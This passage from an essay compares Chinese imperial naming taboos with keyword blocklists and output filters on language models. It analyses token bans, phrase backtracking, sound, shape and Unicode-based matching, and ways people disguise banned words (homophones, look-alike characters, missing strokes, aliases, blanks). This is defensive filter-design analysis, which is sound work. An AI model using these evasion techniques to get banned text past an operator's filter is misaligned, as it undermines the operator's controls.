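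The fragments need not make the text harder for a model to understand. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models ordinary questions cut into tokens at unusual places. On average over 20 tests, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 per cent of its usual performance with random cuts and 90.8 per cent when every character was a separate token. OLMo-2-7B kept the least of the three, at 73.1 and 62.0 per cent. The models nearly always wrote their own answers with the usual tokens, so they would probably spell out "peach" in pieces only if a ban discouraged the normal token.

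An output filter searches the text after the system has joined the tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines a valid division into tokens as one that gives back exactly the original text, so all 16 ways of dividing "peach" give the filter the same text to search.

Banned tokens also occur in harmless words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokeniser may split into "cat" and "atonic". If a developer bans "cat", the model loses every word that starts with that token. In Chinese, banning the Llama token 的事 to suppress "things" would also affect phrases in which 的 comes before another word beginning with 事. A two-byte token, like the first of the two GPT-4 uses for 茶 ("tea"), may be part of dozens of unrelated characters.

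### Banning a phrase

A ban that applies only once the complete phrase appears avoids these false alarms. Paech and colleagues developed one to remove the stock phrases that make machine-written fiction easy to recognise, such as "voice barely above a whisper". After every token, their program checks the text for a listed phrase. When it finds one, it goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and lets the model choose again from there. If "catatonic" is banned, the program does nothing when the model writes "cat" and goes back only if "atonic" follows.

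The developer can set the strength of the ban, *s*, between 0 and 1. The program multiplies the first token's chance by 10^(−10*s*), which makes it ten billion times smaller at full strength. A weaker ban still allows a listed word when the model strongly favors it. Suppose the list contains "tapestry" and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. The model gives "Tapestry" a chance of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", only 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, the chance of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099, but it is still about 20 times as likely as "Mural". The program discards candidates less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so the model writes "Tapestry". A blocklist for political or legal reasons would normally need full strength.

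Paech and colleagues compared their method with ordinary token bans on Google's Gemma 3 12B, using 1,000 writing prompts and lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases. Their method, which goes back and chooses again, removed every listed phrase and slightly improved the writing, as judged by GPT-5. Token bans made the writing unusable even at 2,000 phrases. At 8,000, its score fell to 28 out of 100, compared with 68 for the unrestricted model, and the text was repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

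The drawback is that the program produced text 69 per cent more slowly with 1,000 phrases and 96 per cent more slowly with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases because few users need such long lists, but TC260 recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords. A political blocklist might still slow the model less than these figures suggest, because most of the delay comes from going back, and an ordinary answer should contain far fewer politically sensitive words than a machine-written story contains clichés.

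To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues also trained models not to use the phrases. Every time the program went back, it produced a training example with one rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. The trained versions of Gemma wrote about as well as before, but the training reduced the listed phrases by only 83 to 92 per cent. That is a good result for clichés, but a company that must never show a particular name would still need a filter.

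Like an output filter, this method requires the operator to delay the text slightly. The ban still applies to the form of a word. Paech and colleagues cite earlier research in which translation models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or closely related forms.

### What happens to a blank?

A scribe who came to a forbidden name could leave a blank space and continue down the column. A model can't leave a blank, because it must choose a token at every step. The probabilities in the formula above always add up to 1, so when a developer bans "pear", its share passes to "plum" and "fig", and the model picks a substitute. The closest it can come to leaving a blank is to choose the special token that ends the answer, but that also removes everything after the name.

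If a model is to leave a gap, it has to write one. The options correspond closely to the old ones, but each visible gap is now a character with a code point:

| On paper | In a model's answer | Code point |
|---|---|---|
| Empty space | A space as wide as a Chinese character | U+3000 |
| Empty frame | A square, □ | U+25A1 |
| *Mou* (某), "a certain" | The same word | U+67D0 |
| Name skipped, gap closed | Nothing; the next word follows directly | None |

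The first three are substitutions by the definition used so far. Only the last is a true deletion, like "Wang Chong" for Wang Shichong.

A scribe could see how many characters he was leaving out, but a model may receive several digits as one token and must distinguish the digits within it to mask them accurately. One task in *SubTokenTest* is to hide phone, card and identity numbers by replacing digits with a mark. GPT-4 did this exactly right in 59 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 98 per cent.

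## Does it help to add look-alikes and sound-alikes to the list?

When people keep getting past a blocklist, its operator can add the variants they use, and then everything else that looks or sounds like a listed word. The naming taboo came to forbid more characters in a similar way over roughly a thousand years, although nobody was trying to evade it.

### How the forbidden set grew

The *Records of Ritual* did not require people to avoid words that only sounded like a name. Some scholars thought the Qin already avoided such words, because its officials avoided *zheng* (正, "proper") and the First Emperor's name also appears as 政. Chen Yuan replied that the Qin used the two characters interchangeably, so the officials were avoiding the name itself. According to Adamek, the earliest accepted case dates from the Jin dynasty (265–420), when people in Jingzhou avoided words that sounded like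 the name of the general Yang Hu (羊祜). They called every door (*hu*, 戶) a gate (*men*, 門) and renamed the revenue office from *hucao* to *cicao*.

The homophone taboo reached its height under the Song dynasty. Emperor Gaozong's (r. 1127–1162) given name was Gou (構), and his subjects had to avoid up to 55 other characters that sounded like it. According to the blog post *Naming Taboo in Ancient China* (snowynight, 2022), writers in his reign replaced the everyday word for "dog" (*gou*, 狗) with its synonym *quan* (犬).

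Local officials could have the same effect on a smaller scale. In tenth-century Mengzhou, the names of the governor, his father and his son sounded like the words for "owl", "magpie" and "cricket", so people there called the owl "spit thirteen", the magpie "why are you happy" and the cricket "autumn wind".

Bans on look-alikes were less common. The Tang emperor Wuzong (r. 840–846) was named Yan (炎), so writers also avoided *tan* (談) and *dan* (淡), which contain that character. They wrote 譚 and 澹 instead, which sound the same.

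The best-known objection to the homophone taboo came from the writer Han Yu (768–824), who defended Li He against critics who said that the son of a man named Jinsu must not become a *jinshi*. In his essay *Hui bian* (諱辯, "On Taboos"), Han Yu cited the exemption for sound-alikes and asked whether the son of a man named Ren (仁, "humaneness") would have to stop being a human being (*ren*, 人). He also cited the precedent of the Han dynasty, when people avoided Empress Lü's name, Zhi, but kept using *zhi* (治, "to govern").

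Han Yu's joke about Ren is an argument about false alarms, since sound connects a name to words that have nothing to do with the person. His position was legally correct but went against custom. Feng Zhihong (馮) explains that hearing a parent's name caused distress even if the word was written differently. Official titles were especially awkward because clerks had to address a man by his title. An official whose new title sounded like a family member's name usually asked to be excused, and the court decided whether to allow it. Feng found nobody who asked the court to disregard the custom and insisted on taking the post.

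Long lists eventually became a burden. Around 1266, the Board of Rites of the Yuan dynasty drew up a list of 159 characters to avoid in reports to the emperor. Most were ill-omened words such as "illness" and "death", but Adamek cannot explain why the list also included "law" (法), "teacher" (師) and "filial piety" (孝). Notes in the list extended some entries to sound-alikes, and according to the notes, a few characters had come back into use. In 1314, the Board and scholars of the Hanlin Academy proposed a shorter list because petitioners had too many characters to avoid.

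The homophone taboo declined under the Ming and Qing. A leading Ming minister nevertheless described an edict from the winter of 1519–20 that forbade people to raise pigs, partly because the word for "pig" (豬) sounds like the imperial family's surname, Zhu (朱). He wrote that people all over the country slaughtered or drowned their animals. Historians have questioned whether the edict is authentic.

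### What writers did when sound was forbidden

Adamek observes that substitutes with exactly the same sound became rarer once homophones were taboo too. Writers who still wanted to keep some of the sound used a substitute that sounded similar, as they did for the Song founder's *kuang*. This might help predict what happens when an operator widens a blocklist.

Later evidence fits this pattern. Exact sound-alikes came back as the homophone taboo declined, as in the late Ming and Qing substitutes for Changluo and *hong*. But Adamek gives no counts, and the earlier drop is unsurprising, because using a forbidden homophone would have broken the taboo.

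The other is his cautious link between the decline of the homophone taboo and silent reading, which began to spread in the Southern Song (1127–1279). Yet most of the disguises in the Chinese restaurant reviews that Wan and colleagues collected were based on sound, even though people presumably read the reviews silently. If sound mattered little to silent readers, we would expect people evading a filter on a screen to change the sound and keep the shape. Feng's explanation of the taboo reconciles the two, because silent reading spares people from hearing a name, but they can still sound out a phrase in their heads.

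### Counting edits

A modern filter can widen its list by tolerating small differences in spelling. The *edit distance* between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Peear" is one edit from "pear", and "paer" is two, because swapping two letters takes two replacements. A filter that allows one edit catches "peear", but it also blocks "year", "near", "hear" and "wear". Counting only lower-case letters, the entry for "pear" now covers 231 strings instead of one.

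Many Chinese words have only two characters, so one edit can change half the word. If a filter also blocked words one edit away from each entry, an entry for *baitian* (白天), "daytime", would block *jintian* (今天), "today", and *mingtian* (明天), "tomorrow".

Matching by edit distance works well for honest mistakes. *Digital Medicines Information at National Scale* (2026) reports on 1.5 million searches in MediVerify, a medicine lookup service. About 85 per cent matched a name exactly, 10 per cent were one edit away, 3 per cent were two, and 2 per cent were three or more. Allowing two edits would therefore find about 13 of every 15 misspelt or incomplete names. These users wanted the service to recognise the medicine, but someone evading a filter can keep adding edits as long as readers can still understand the word.

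Banks have a problem closer to that of an output filter, because they must compare customers with official lists of sanctioned people and companies. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested common matching methods on 260 company names and 429 addresses from the American list. Each had one variant that referred to the same company or address and another that looked similar but referred to a different one. For example, "NPC International" is only one edit from "NVC International", which they counted as a different company, but 12 edits from "N.P.C. Int'l", which they counted as the same one.

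The older methods, including edit distance, gave similar average scores to the right and wrong variants. Requiring a closer match reduced false alarms but missed more real matches. Language models produced 92 per cent fewer false alarms than the best of these methods and found 11 per cent more matches. But they took nearly half a second per comparison, while the older methods finished all 400 comparisons in a speed test in about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose using exact and approximate matching for the clear cases and a language model for the rest. This cut the average running time by 45 per cent without reducing accuracy.

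False-alarm rates also depend heavily on the test material. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a method that compares three-character pieces of company names never wrongly matched two companies chosen at random, but it was wrong 4.6 per cent of the time when the names shared a distinctive word. An operator who tests a widened blocklist on random text may likewise underestimate its false-alarm rate.

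### Matching by sound

A filter that matches by sound converts both the text and the blocklist to a phonetic spelling before comparing them. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) describes the usual Chinese version, which uses pinyin. Most systems ignore tones, and some also merge sounds that speakers of regional dialects confuse.

If a blocklist contains *li* (梨), "pear", and the filter ignores tones, the entry also matches the words for "inside" (里) and "strength" (力) and the surname Li (李). If the filter also treats *n* and *l* as the same sound, the entry matches *ni* (你), "you", and the filter blocks a large share of Chinese conversation.

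Longer entries produce fewer accidental matches when a filter compares text by sound. Mandarin has about 400 syllables, ignoring tones. If all of them were equally common, a one-character entry would match by accident about once in 400 characters, a two-character entry once in 160,000, and a three-character entry once in 64 million. Accidental matches are more frequent in practice because some syllables are much more common than others and a blocklist has many entries.

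*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on two collections of Chinese comments in which a program had replaced offensive words with sound-alikes. Its matching ignored tones and merged five pairs of easily confused sounds. It then added a context check, in which a language model judged whether the listed word fitted the sentence better than the written one. The last column below is calculated from the paper's results.

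| Collection and list | Method | Recall | Matches that were right | False alarms per 1,000 unaltered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCloakCN, 387 entries | Sound only | 92.7% | 11.4% | 192 |
| ToxiCloakCN, 387 entries | Sound and context | 69.1% | 91.0% | 2 |
| COLDataset, 115 entries | Sound only | 94.7% | 86.5% | 10 |
| COLDataset, 115 entries | Sound and context | 88.4% | 99.7% | 0.2 |

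When it compared only sound, the method found nearly all the disguised characters, but in the first collection almost nine out of ten matches were wrong. For example, it matched *ganjing* (干净), "clean", to *gangjing* (杠精), slang for someone who argues for the sake of it. The longer list probably explains part of the difference between the collections. Ma and colleagues also warn that single-character entries cause especially many false alarms.

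Ma and colleagues' map of sound-alikes for the first collection has 3,613 characters and 141,683 links, so each character has on average at least 38 others that count as having the same sound. Song officials faced a problem of similar size, since Emperor Gaozong's name had up to 55 sound-alikes.

The recall figures are probably too high for real use, because the lists contained the very words that the program had disguised, and the program disguised them more regularly than people do. Guo and colleagues point out that near-homophones are far more common in real posts than exact ones, and that simple pinyin matching misses many of them. Adding the toneless pinyin to each comment helped GPT-4o only modestly. It found 125 of 250 offensive comments, up from 109, but wrongly flagged nine of the 250 harmless ones, up from six. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

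Abbreviations are harder still. Yang and colleagues note that the initials "SR" can stand for *shengri* (生日), "birthday", or for a phrase about killing someone. A filter that added the initials of every entry to its list would risk blocking birthday greetings that use "SR".

### Matching by shape

Matching by shape requires a table of look-alike characters. The Latin *a* and the Cyrillic *а*, for example, look identical but have different code points (U+0061 and U+0430), and normalisation does not merge them. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for checking automatic transcriptions, mentions two lists that Unicode publishes for such cases, one of visually confusable characters and one of characters that often look identical in typefaces with a matching design.

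Tables of look-alikes vary greatly in size. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of programs that detect machine-written text, used a table with 47 look-alikes for basic Latin letters, digits and signs, while Unicode's has 1,861. The short table covered every replacement in the test except a Cyrillic letter that resembles a capital I. Because of this gap, only 31 per cent of the altered documents were restored exactly. The gap would do less harm in a keyword filter, where it would affect only entries that contain a capital I.

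Matching by shape also causes false alarms. Every letter in the Russian word *сор* ("litter") looks like a Latin letter, so the filter would match it to the English "cop". In Chinese, 末 (*mo*, "end") and 未 (*wei*, "not yet") differ only in which horizontal stroke is longer. If an operator listed 末 by itself, a table that linked the two characters would also block 未.

When Ma and colleagues replaced their map of sounds with a map of shapes and kept the context check, the method scored 94.9 per cent on whole sentences, compared with 70.3 per cent for an existing spelling corrector. They published no results for shape matching without the context check, so it is unclear how many false alarms the shape map would cause by itself.

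### What a wider list costs

When few answers contain a disguised word, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked answers are blocked by mistake. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 answers, of which 100 contain a disguised word. A widened list with a recall of 80 per cent catches 80 of them. If it also blocks 0.2 per cent of the other 999,900, it stops about 2,000 answers that contain no disguised word. Only 80 of the roughly 2,080 blocked answers, or about 4 per cent, are blocked correctly.

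In general, if *d* is the share of answers with a disguised word, *r* the recall and *a* the false-alarm rate, then

share of blocks that are right = rd / (rd + a(1 − d)).

| Change to the example | Disguised answers caught | Innocent answers blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Recall of 100% | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.02% | 80 | 200 | 29% |
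| 10,000 disguised answers instead of 100 | 8,000 | 1,980 | 80% |

Catching every answer that should be blocked would hardly raise the share of blocks that are correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008 per cent, or one innocent answer in 12,500.

The assumed rate of 0.2 per cent is optimistic. Ma and colleagues' better result for sound alone was 10 false alarms per 1,000 characters. If these errors were evenly and independently spread, about 95 per cent of innocent 300-character answers would contain at least one. With the context check, the figure would be about 6 per cent. Real errors cluster, and these comments came from searches for sensitive subjects, so fewer ordinary chatbot answers should trigger a false alarm. But even a low error rate per character can flag far too many whole answers.

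False alarms are a familiar problem for banks. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes their screening industry as "almost manically driven" by the cost of false alarms. OpenSanctions hopes language models can sort the alerts so that people don't have to read them all. A bank can delay a payment while someone checks it, but a chatbot usually has to decide at once. Even an exact match can stop innocent answers, as the block on the name David Mayer showed.

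The Song court could impose a much broader rule because its subjects found substitute words themselves. A writer who could not use *gou* for "dog" wrote *quan*, and the sentence kept its meaning. When an output filter blocks an answer about dogs, the reader gets no substitute and often no explanation.

### Which workarounds does it catch?

A list widened with look-alikes and sound-alikes can catch only workarounds that keep part of the listed word's sound or shape. Most of the disguises in Wan and colleagues' reviews do, even those written in letters or phonetic symbols, which a filter could also convert to sounds. Few of the aliases that Zhang and colleagues studied would be caught, since a table of sounds or shapes would not connect a name like "Staring at the Sea" with Barack Obama.

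Shape matching suits characters with missing strokes, because one table entry can link the incomplete character to the complete one. Split characters need a separate table of components. Blanks, descriptions and allusions give the filter nothing to compare with the listed characters.

The defence therefore only partly carries over to keyword filters. It catches more disguises based on sound or shape, but for short words it usually produces too many false alarms to justify blocking an answer outright. It is more useful for long, distinctive names, or for selecting texts for a more accurate check.

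It is less clear whether a wider list pushes people to choose substitutes by meaning instead of sound. The Chinese record has some examples of this, such as the owl called "spit thirteen". Adamek also tells of Wang Sengyan, who avoided sound-alikes by calling an ink-stone an "ink-pond" and a drum "skin quivers". But Han writers had preferred synonyms long before homophones were taboo, so many people had no need to switch. Others still chose substitutes by sound, using near-homophones.

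Modern users may be doing the same. Guo and colleagues cite research in which near-homophones were the main way of evading moderation on Chinese social media. These users may have moved away from exact homophones because filters caught them. But Guo and colleagues also found the same kinds of replacement in harmless comments, so the users may simply have enjoyed the wordplay. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same users before and after a platform widened its list.

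## Can a filter restore the original word before it checks?

To avoid listing every variant of a word, an operator can try to convert variants back to the original before checking the text against the existing list. Chinese editors similarly changed taboo substitutes back to the original characters. According to Adamek, this practice probably began under the Jin dynasty (265–420) and flourished under the Tang. The editors recovered many names but also introduced new mistakes, some of which a filter could easily repeat.

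### Dating a text and recovering a name

A taboo form can show when a text was written or printed. Wang Hongxu's draft biographies for the official history of the Ming came out in two nearly identical editions, in 1714 and 1723. The cover page of the second omits the last stroke of *shen* (慎) because the Yongzheng emperor, whose name contained a similar character (禛), had taken the throne in 1722.

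The same kind of evidence exposed a forgery. According to an inscription on a famous zither, one craftsman carved the instrument in 768 and another repaired it in 795. The Song writer Yue Ke noticed that the character *zhen* (貞) in the inscription lacked its last stroke, which was left out out of respect for an emperor who reigned from 1022 to 1063. The inscription therefore could not be older than his reign.

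Scholars are wary of dating a book by a single taboo character, and several taboos from the same period are much better evidence. Some books from the reign of the Ming emperor Wanli (1572–1620) contain a shortened *li* (曆) that looks just like the taboo form for the Qianlong emperor's name, although Qianlong came to the throne more than a century later.

Scholars recover a name by combining a known substitution with a second source. Three histories tell of a man who married into the imperial family of the Northern Wei and came to harm under Emperor Xiaowu. One calls him Zhang Huan (張歡), and the other two call him Zhang Xin, each using a different character for *xin* (欣 and 忻). The Northern Qi avoided *huan* because it was the name of their first emperor's father, and replaced it with either of these characters. The substitution explains the different names, and the matching stories show that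 they belong to one man.

### When changing back adds mistakes

Han substitutes were fairly easy to undo, because an editor who found *guo* only had to decide whether it was the original word or stood for *bang*. The Tang founder's name, *yuan* (淵), was harder to restore, because an editor had to check three common words: "water" (水), "river" (川) and "spring" (泉). The same substitute could also stand for two names, as *wu* (武) did for *hu* (虎), "tiger", under the Tang and for a different *wu* (戊) under the Later Liang.

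Suppose a text contains 泉 1,000 times, and 30 of these stand for 淵. An editor who changes every 泉 to 淵 corrects those 30 but introduces 970 errors, whereas the unedited text would have only 30.

Judging each case separately can still leave the text with more errors. An editor who is right 95 per cent of the time wrongly changes about 48 of the 970 genuine springs and overlooks one or two of the 30 substitutes. That makes about 50 mistakes, compared with 30 in the untouched text. If the editor's error rate is the same for both kinds, it must be below 3 per cent for the editing to improve the text.

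Unlike an editor, a filter does not have to publish the restored version, so it can search both that version and the text as written. A wrong restoration does no harm unless it produces a listed word. But if 淵 is on the list, each of the 970 springs causes a false alarm.

Shortened names cause a similar problem. The general Wang Shichong became Wang Chong (王充) when a writer left out the forbidden *shi*, but Wang Chong is also the name of a well-known first-century philosopher. A program that always restored the *shi* would wrongly change the philosopher's name to Wang Shichong.

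Sometimes a later writer removed the clue needed to restore the original word. Zhao Kui changed Fangcheng (方城) to Wancheng (万城), using a character that looks like *fang* without its top dot. Adamek notes that people later wrote the name as 萬城 by mistake. 万 and 萬 are the short and full forms of *wan*, "ten thousand", so whoever made the change presumably thought he was correcting the spelling, but the full form looks nothing like *fang*.

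### Unicode's standard forms

That mistake was a kind of normalisation. Replacing a variant with its standard form helps a filter only if the standard form is closer than the variant to the word on the filter's list.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms. Two, NFC and NFD, deal with characters that a computer can store in more than one way. For example, "é" can be a single code point or an "e" followed by a separate accent. NFD always splits such characters, and NFC normally joins them. The other two, NFKC and NFKD, also replace stylistic variants, such as the wide Latin letters used in Chinese and Japanese text, circled digits and the single character "ﬁ".

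NFKC and NFKD catch more variants, but the Unicode Consortium warns against applying them blindly to any text. For instance, they turn 2⁵ into 25. A filter should therefore search a normalised copy and show the user the original.

When text arrives in pieces, the filter has to normalise again around each join, because two normalised pieces can form a string that is not normalised. For example, if one piece ends in "cafe" and the next begins with a separate accent, the word becomes "café" only when the filter joins them.

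The next step is usually case folding, which converts text to lowercase and also makes changes such as replacing the German "ß" with "ss", so that "Straße" matches "STRASSE". UnicodeFYI's *NFKC (Compatibility Composition)* gives a short search function that applies NFKC and then case folding.

A filter can also delete invisible characters, which could otherwise break up a listed word without the reader noticing. But some of these characters have a legitimate use. In Persian, the words for "names of" and "a letter" have the same visible letters in the same order, and differ only by an invisible character that stops two letters from joining. If "a letter" were on a blocklist, a filter that deleted this character would also block "names of".

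### The skeleton

None of these steps connects a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. For look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, defines a *skeleton*, a simplified version of a string that is the same for all strings that look alike. For text written from left to right, a program computes it in four steps:

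1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove the invisible characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, the character or characters that represent everything of similar appearance. A character without an entry in the table stays as it is.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The prototype of the digit 1 is a small "l", so the skeleton of "pear1" is "pearl". "Pearl" written with a Cyrillic "а" has the same skeleton. The filter computes skeletons for the text and the blocklist, then compares them. For text in right-to-left scripts, the filter first puts the characters in the order they appear on the screen.

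This method can match strings that do not look alike, because if one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three get the same prototype. The Unicode Consortium accepts that the test may be "overly inclusive", because measuring the similarity of each pair of characters would take much more computation and better data. Skeletons are also unsuitable for display. They can change with a new version of Unicode, so an operator who stores them has to recompute them after each update.

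The order of the steps matters too. Paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* lists 31 characters for which NFKC and the table of look-alikes give different results. One is the long s (ſ) found in old books, which NFKC changes to "s" and the skeleton to "f". If "sail" is on the list and the text has "ſail", a filter that starts with NFKC finds the word, while one that computes only the skeleton gets "fail". Case folding, however, can hide a word if it comes first. When a capital "I" replaces the "l" in "pearl", folding first gives "peari", while computing the skeleton first gives "pearl". A filter can avoid choosing an order by searching the results of both.

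Textual scholars also have to undo changes in the right order. An encyclopedia from 1013 recorded that the Tang had renamed the mountain Hengyue (恆岳) because of an emperor called Heng. *Heng* was taboo again under the Song, so the compilers wrote Changyue (常岳). Late Ming printers had to avoid 常 and replaced it with another *chang* (嘗). In the printed text, Changyue therefore loses its name because the emperor was called Heng. To understand the passage, a reader must undo the Ming change first and then the Song one.

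| Step | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| NFC or NFD | The same character stored in different ways | Wide letters, ligatures |
| NFKC or NFKD | Those too | Look-alikes from other alphabets |
| Case folding | Capitals | Any change other than case |
| Removing invisible characters | Hidden interruptions in a word | Visible ones, as in "p-e-a-r" |
| Skeleton | Look-alikes in Unicode's table | Sound-alikes, synonyms, descriptions and blanks |

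### Do Unicode's data link taboo forms to the originals?

Normalisation changes few Chinese characters. It replaces Unicode's compatibility ideographs, which are mostly duplicates inherited from older character sets. In *Stabilizing CJK Compatibility Ideographs through the use of Standardized Variants*, Lunde (2012) counted 1,002 of them and explained that all four normalisation forms convert them to the ordinary characters. The incomplete *xuan* (𤣥) isn't a compatibility ideograph, so normalisation leaves it unchanged.

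A filter could instead use the data that Unicode publishes about Chinese characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Han Database (Unihan)* (2026) lists fuzzy matching as one reason to record how characters are related. The draft files in *unihan database*, a collection for expert review, cover simplified and traditional forms, characters of similar meaning, and "spoofing" variants, which people might confuse by sight. Jenkins (2019), in *Unihan Ad Hoc Report on Variant Changes*, had proposed a separate field for spoofing variants. No file is specifically for taboo forms, although one of the general files could include some of them.

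A filter can restore the wrong word even when it links two characters correctly. 万 is the simplified form of 萬, so a program that converts simplified characters to traditional ones would change 万城 to 萬城 and repeat the old mistake.

Lunde's list of unusual characters links 𤣥 to the complete *xuan* (玄), but a filter that used the whole list would also treat the "ping" of "ping-pong" (乒) as "soldier" (兵). An operator would be safer making a short table of taboo forms by hand. The Unicode standard allows developers to add to the table of look-alikes if they list the additions precisely.

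Newly encoded taboo forms may be easier for a filter to restore. The IRG, the international group that prepares Chinese characters for encoding, wants people who submit rare forms from ancient documents or tombstone carvings to identify the ordinary character behind each one. Unicode can then represent the rare form as a variation sequence, which is the ordinary character followed by an invisible code that selects the shape. When a filter removes invisible characters, the ordinary character remains. This would work for many of the characters with missing strokes on Tang epitaphs, but not for 𤣥, which already has its own code point.

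A lookup table cannot restore every altered character. *避諱字(Handling of taboo glyphs)* discusses a seal-script dictionary in which the editors could complete ten characters from their printed shapes, but needed another edition to restore two that the printer had replaced. One of the replacements is *zheng* (正), printed in place of *zhen* (禛) from the Yongzheng emperor's name. The dictionary also has a real entry for *zheng* in another volume, so a program that changed every *zheng* to *zhen* would correct the altered entry but corrupt the real one.

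Some characters with missing strokes are ambiguous in the same way. One Tang text of the *Records of Ritual* omits three strokes from *ji* (基), "foundation", because the character was part of Emperor Xuanzong's name. The remaining strokes form *qi* (其), "its", one of the most common words in classical Chinese. Scholars can also misread an incomplete character. In Song and Ming editions of a Tang history, the name of the writer Yao Ting (姚珽) lacks its last stroke. The compilers of a Qing edition misread the incomplete character as *ban* (班), and other works copied the mistake.

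Restoration therefore works well against stroke omission when the incomplete form has no other use. One table entry catches every 𤣥, and the only false alarms come from texts that discuss the form itself. When the omission leaves ordinary characters, as with 目田 for 自由 ("freedom"), the filter has to check more of the text. The two characters rarely occur together by chance, but they do in phrases about field trials in agricultural projects (项目田间), where 目 ends one word and 田 begins the next.

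### Restoring from context

A reader who comes across "She picked a ripe pair from the tree" will probably suspect that the writer meant "pear". A language model can make the same inference by combining two estimates: how well each possible word fits the sentence, and how likely a person who meant that word would be to write what is on the page. Let *c* be the rest of the sentence, *w* what is written, and *o* a word the writer may have meant. Then

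P(o | w, c) = P(o | c) · P(w | o) / Σ_k P(k | c) · P(w | k),

where P(o | w, c) is the chance that the writer meant *o*, and the sum runs over all the words *k* that he could have meant.

The first column of figures in the next table gives invented estimates of how well five words fit the sentence. The second gives the assumed probability that someone who means each word writes "pair", which is 1 in 100 for "pear", 1 in 100,000 for any other fruit, and 1 for "pair" itself.

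| Word meant | From the sentence alone | If the page has "pair" | If the page has a gap and writers often leave out "pear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 50% | 0.2% | 2% |
| pear | 20% | 66% | 96% |
| plum | 20% | 0.1% | 1% |
| fig | 9.9% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |
| pair | 0.1% | 33% | under 0.1% |

"Pair" hardly fits the sentence, but it is still a serious possibility because people usually write the word they mean. A filter that blocked this sentence would be wrong a third of the time. If the sentence contained "paer" instead, which isn't a word, "pear" would be almost certain.

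The context check by Ma and colleagues is a practical version of this method. It avoided most of the false matches that comparing sounds alone produced, but it missed more of the disguised words.

When a substitute is chosen by meaning or allusion, its written form may contain few clues to the original word. On average, even native speakers failed to understand about a quarter of the aliases that Zhang and colleagues showed them. An operator can add a popular alias to a table once it becomes known, but listing "shrub" for the former president Bush would still cause many false alarms, as 泉 does for 淵, because most texts that mention shrubs are about plants.

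For substitution, then, this defence carries over best when the substitute keeps the sound or shape of the original and looks out of place in the sentence. Recovering the original from a well-chosen synonym is much less reliable. An editor of an old text would look for another copy, but a filter has no other copy of an answer that a model has just written.

### Filling a blank

A blank contains no letters or strokes to compare. If people are equally likely to leave out any word, P(w | o) is the same for every word and cancels out of the formula, leaving only each word's probability given the rest of the sentence. In the example, the best guess is "apple", which is right half the time. A better model could estimate the probabilities more accurately, but with the same information it could not guess right more often.

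But people who observe a taboo do not leave out words at random. Suppose that only "pear" is forbidden, and that writers leave it out once in 100 times but other words only once in 10,000. The gap then stands for "pear" in 96 per cent of cases, as the last column of the table shows. If "plum" were forbidden as well, the gap would stand for each of the two words in about 49 per cent of cases.

Chinese editors often had to work out which name a taboo had replaced, and they sometimes chose wrongly. Several passages in the *History of the Northern Dynasties* are about a "Li *hui*", or "Li [taboo]". Most refer to Li Hu, the grandfather of the Tang founder, so editors of another history with the same passages put Li Hu in all of them, but one was about the founder's father, Li Bing.

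In another case, the editors used the wrong dynasty's list. In a passage in the *Old History of the Five Dynasties*, a man had to change his name because it contained a character from the name of "Taizu", a title that many dynasties gave their founder. The eighteenth-century editors took this to mean the Song founder, Kuangyin, and concluded that the missing character was *kuang*. But the passage came from an older record of the Later Zhou, whose own Taizu was named Wei.

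A filter has two advantages here. Its operator knows which list of forbidden words applies, and the filter does not need to identify the missing word exactly. If a gap can only stand for "pear" or "plum" and both are forbidden, the filter can block the sentence without deciding between them.

Neither advantage helps much if people leave gaps for other reasons. Even in old Chinese texts, an empty frame may mark a character that somebody could not read, and *mou* may mean "such-and-such". Chatbots write letters with a space for the recipient's name, make fill-in exercises for schoolchildren and hide phone numbers on request. If a blocklist has thousands of words, many of these gaps will fit at least one of them.

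Restoration is therefore a poor general defence against blanking, since it would either miss most of the omitted words or block many ordinary forms and exercises. It works better when the missing word appears elsewhere in the conversation. A commentator wrongly guessed that a "Xiao *hui*" in the *Book of the Southern Qi* was Xiao Luan. Scholars identified him as Xiao Shunzhi because the *Book of the Song* has the same passage with his name in it. If a user asks about a person by name and the model's answer refers to "a certain official", a filter that reads the question together with the answer can often restore the name in the same way.

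## When must a filter judge meaning instead of words?

Even when a filter correctly restores a missing word, the word alone may not show whether the text is objectionable. That can depend on what the writer meant, and sometimes on why the word is missing. The Qing court faced this problem with the Chinese words for "barbarian".

### When a blank became an offence

The Qing emperors were Manchus, and Chinese writers had long used four mostly derogatory words, *hu*, *lu*, *yi* and *di* (胡虜夷狄), for the peoples beyond their borders. Okamoto (1998) reports in *The Situation of Chinese Censorship under Emperor Yongzheng* that the Kangxi emperor told the court's historians in edicts that they need not avoid *yi* and *lu*. Publishers were more cautious. A revised edition of one official's works, for example, leaves out the word "brigand" where it meant the Manchus. Okamoto finds that this self-restraint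 grew under the Yongzheng emperor, who severely punished writers and their families.

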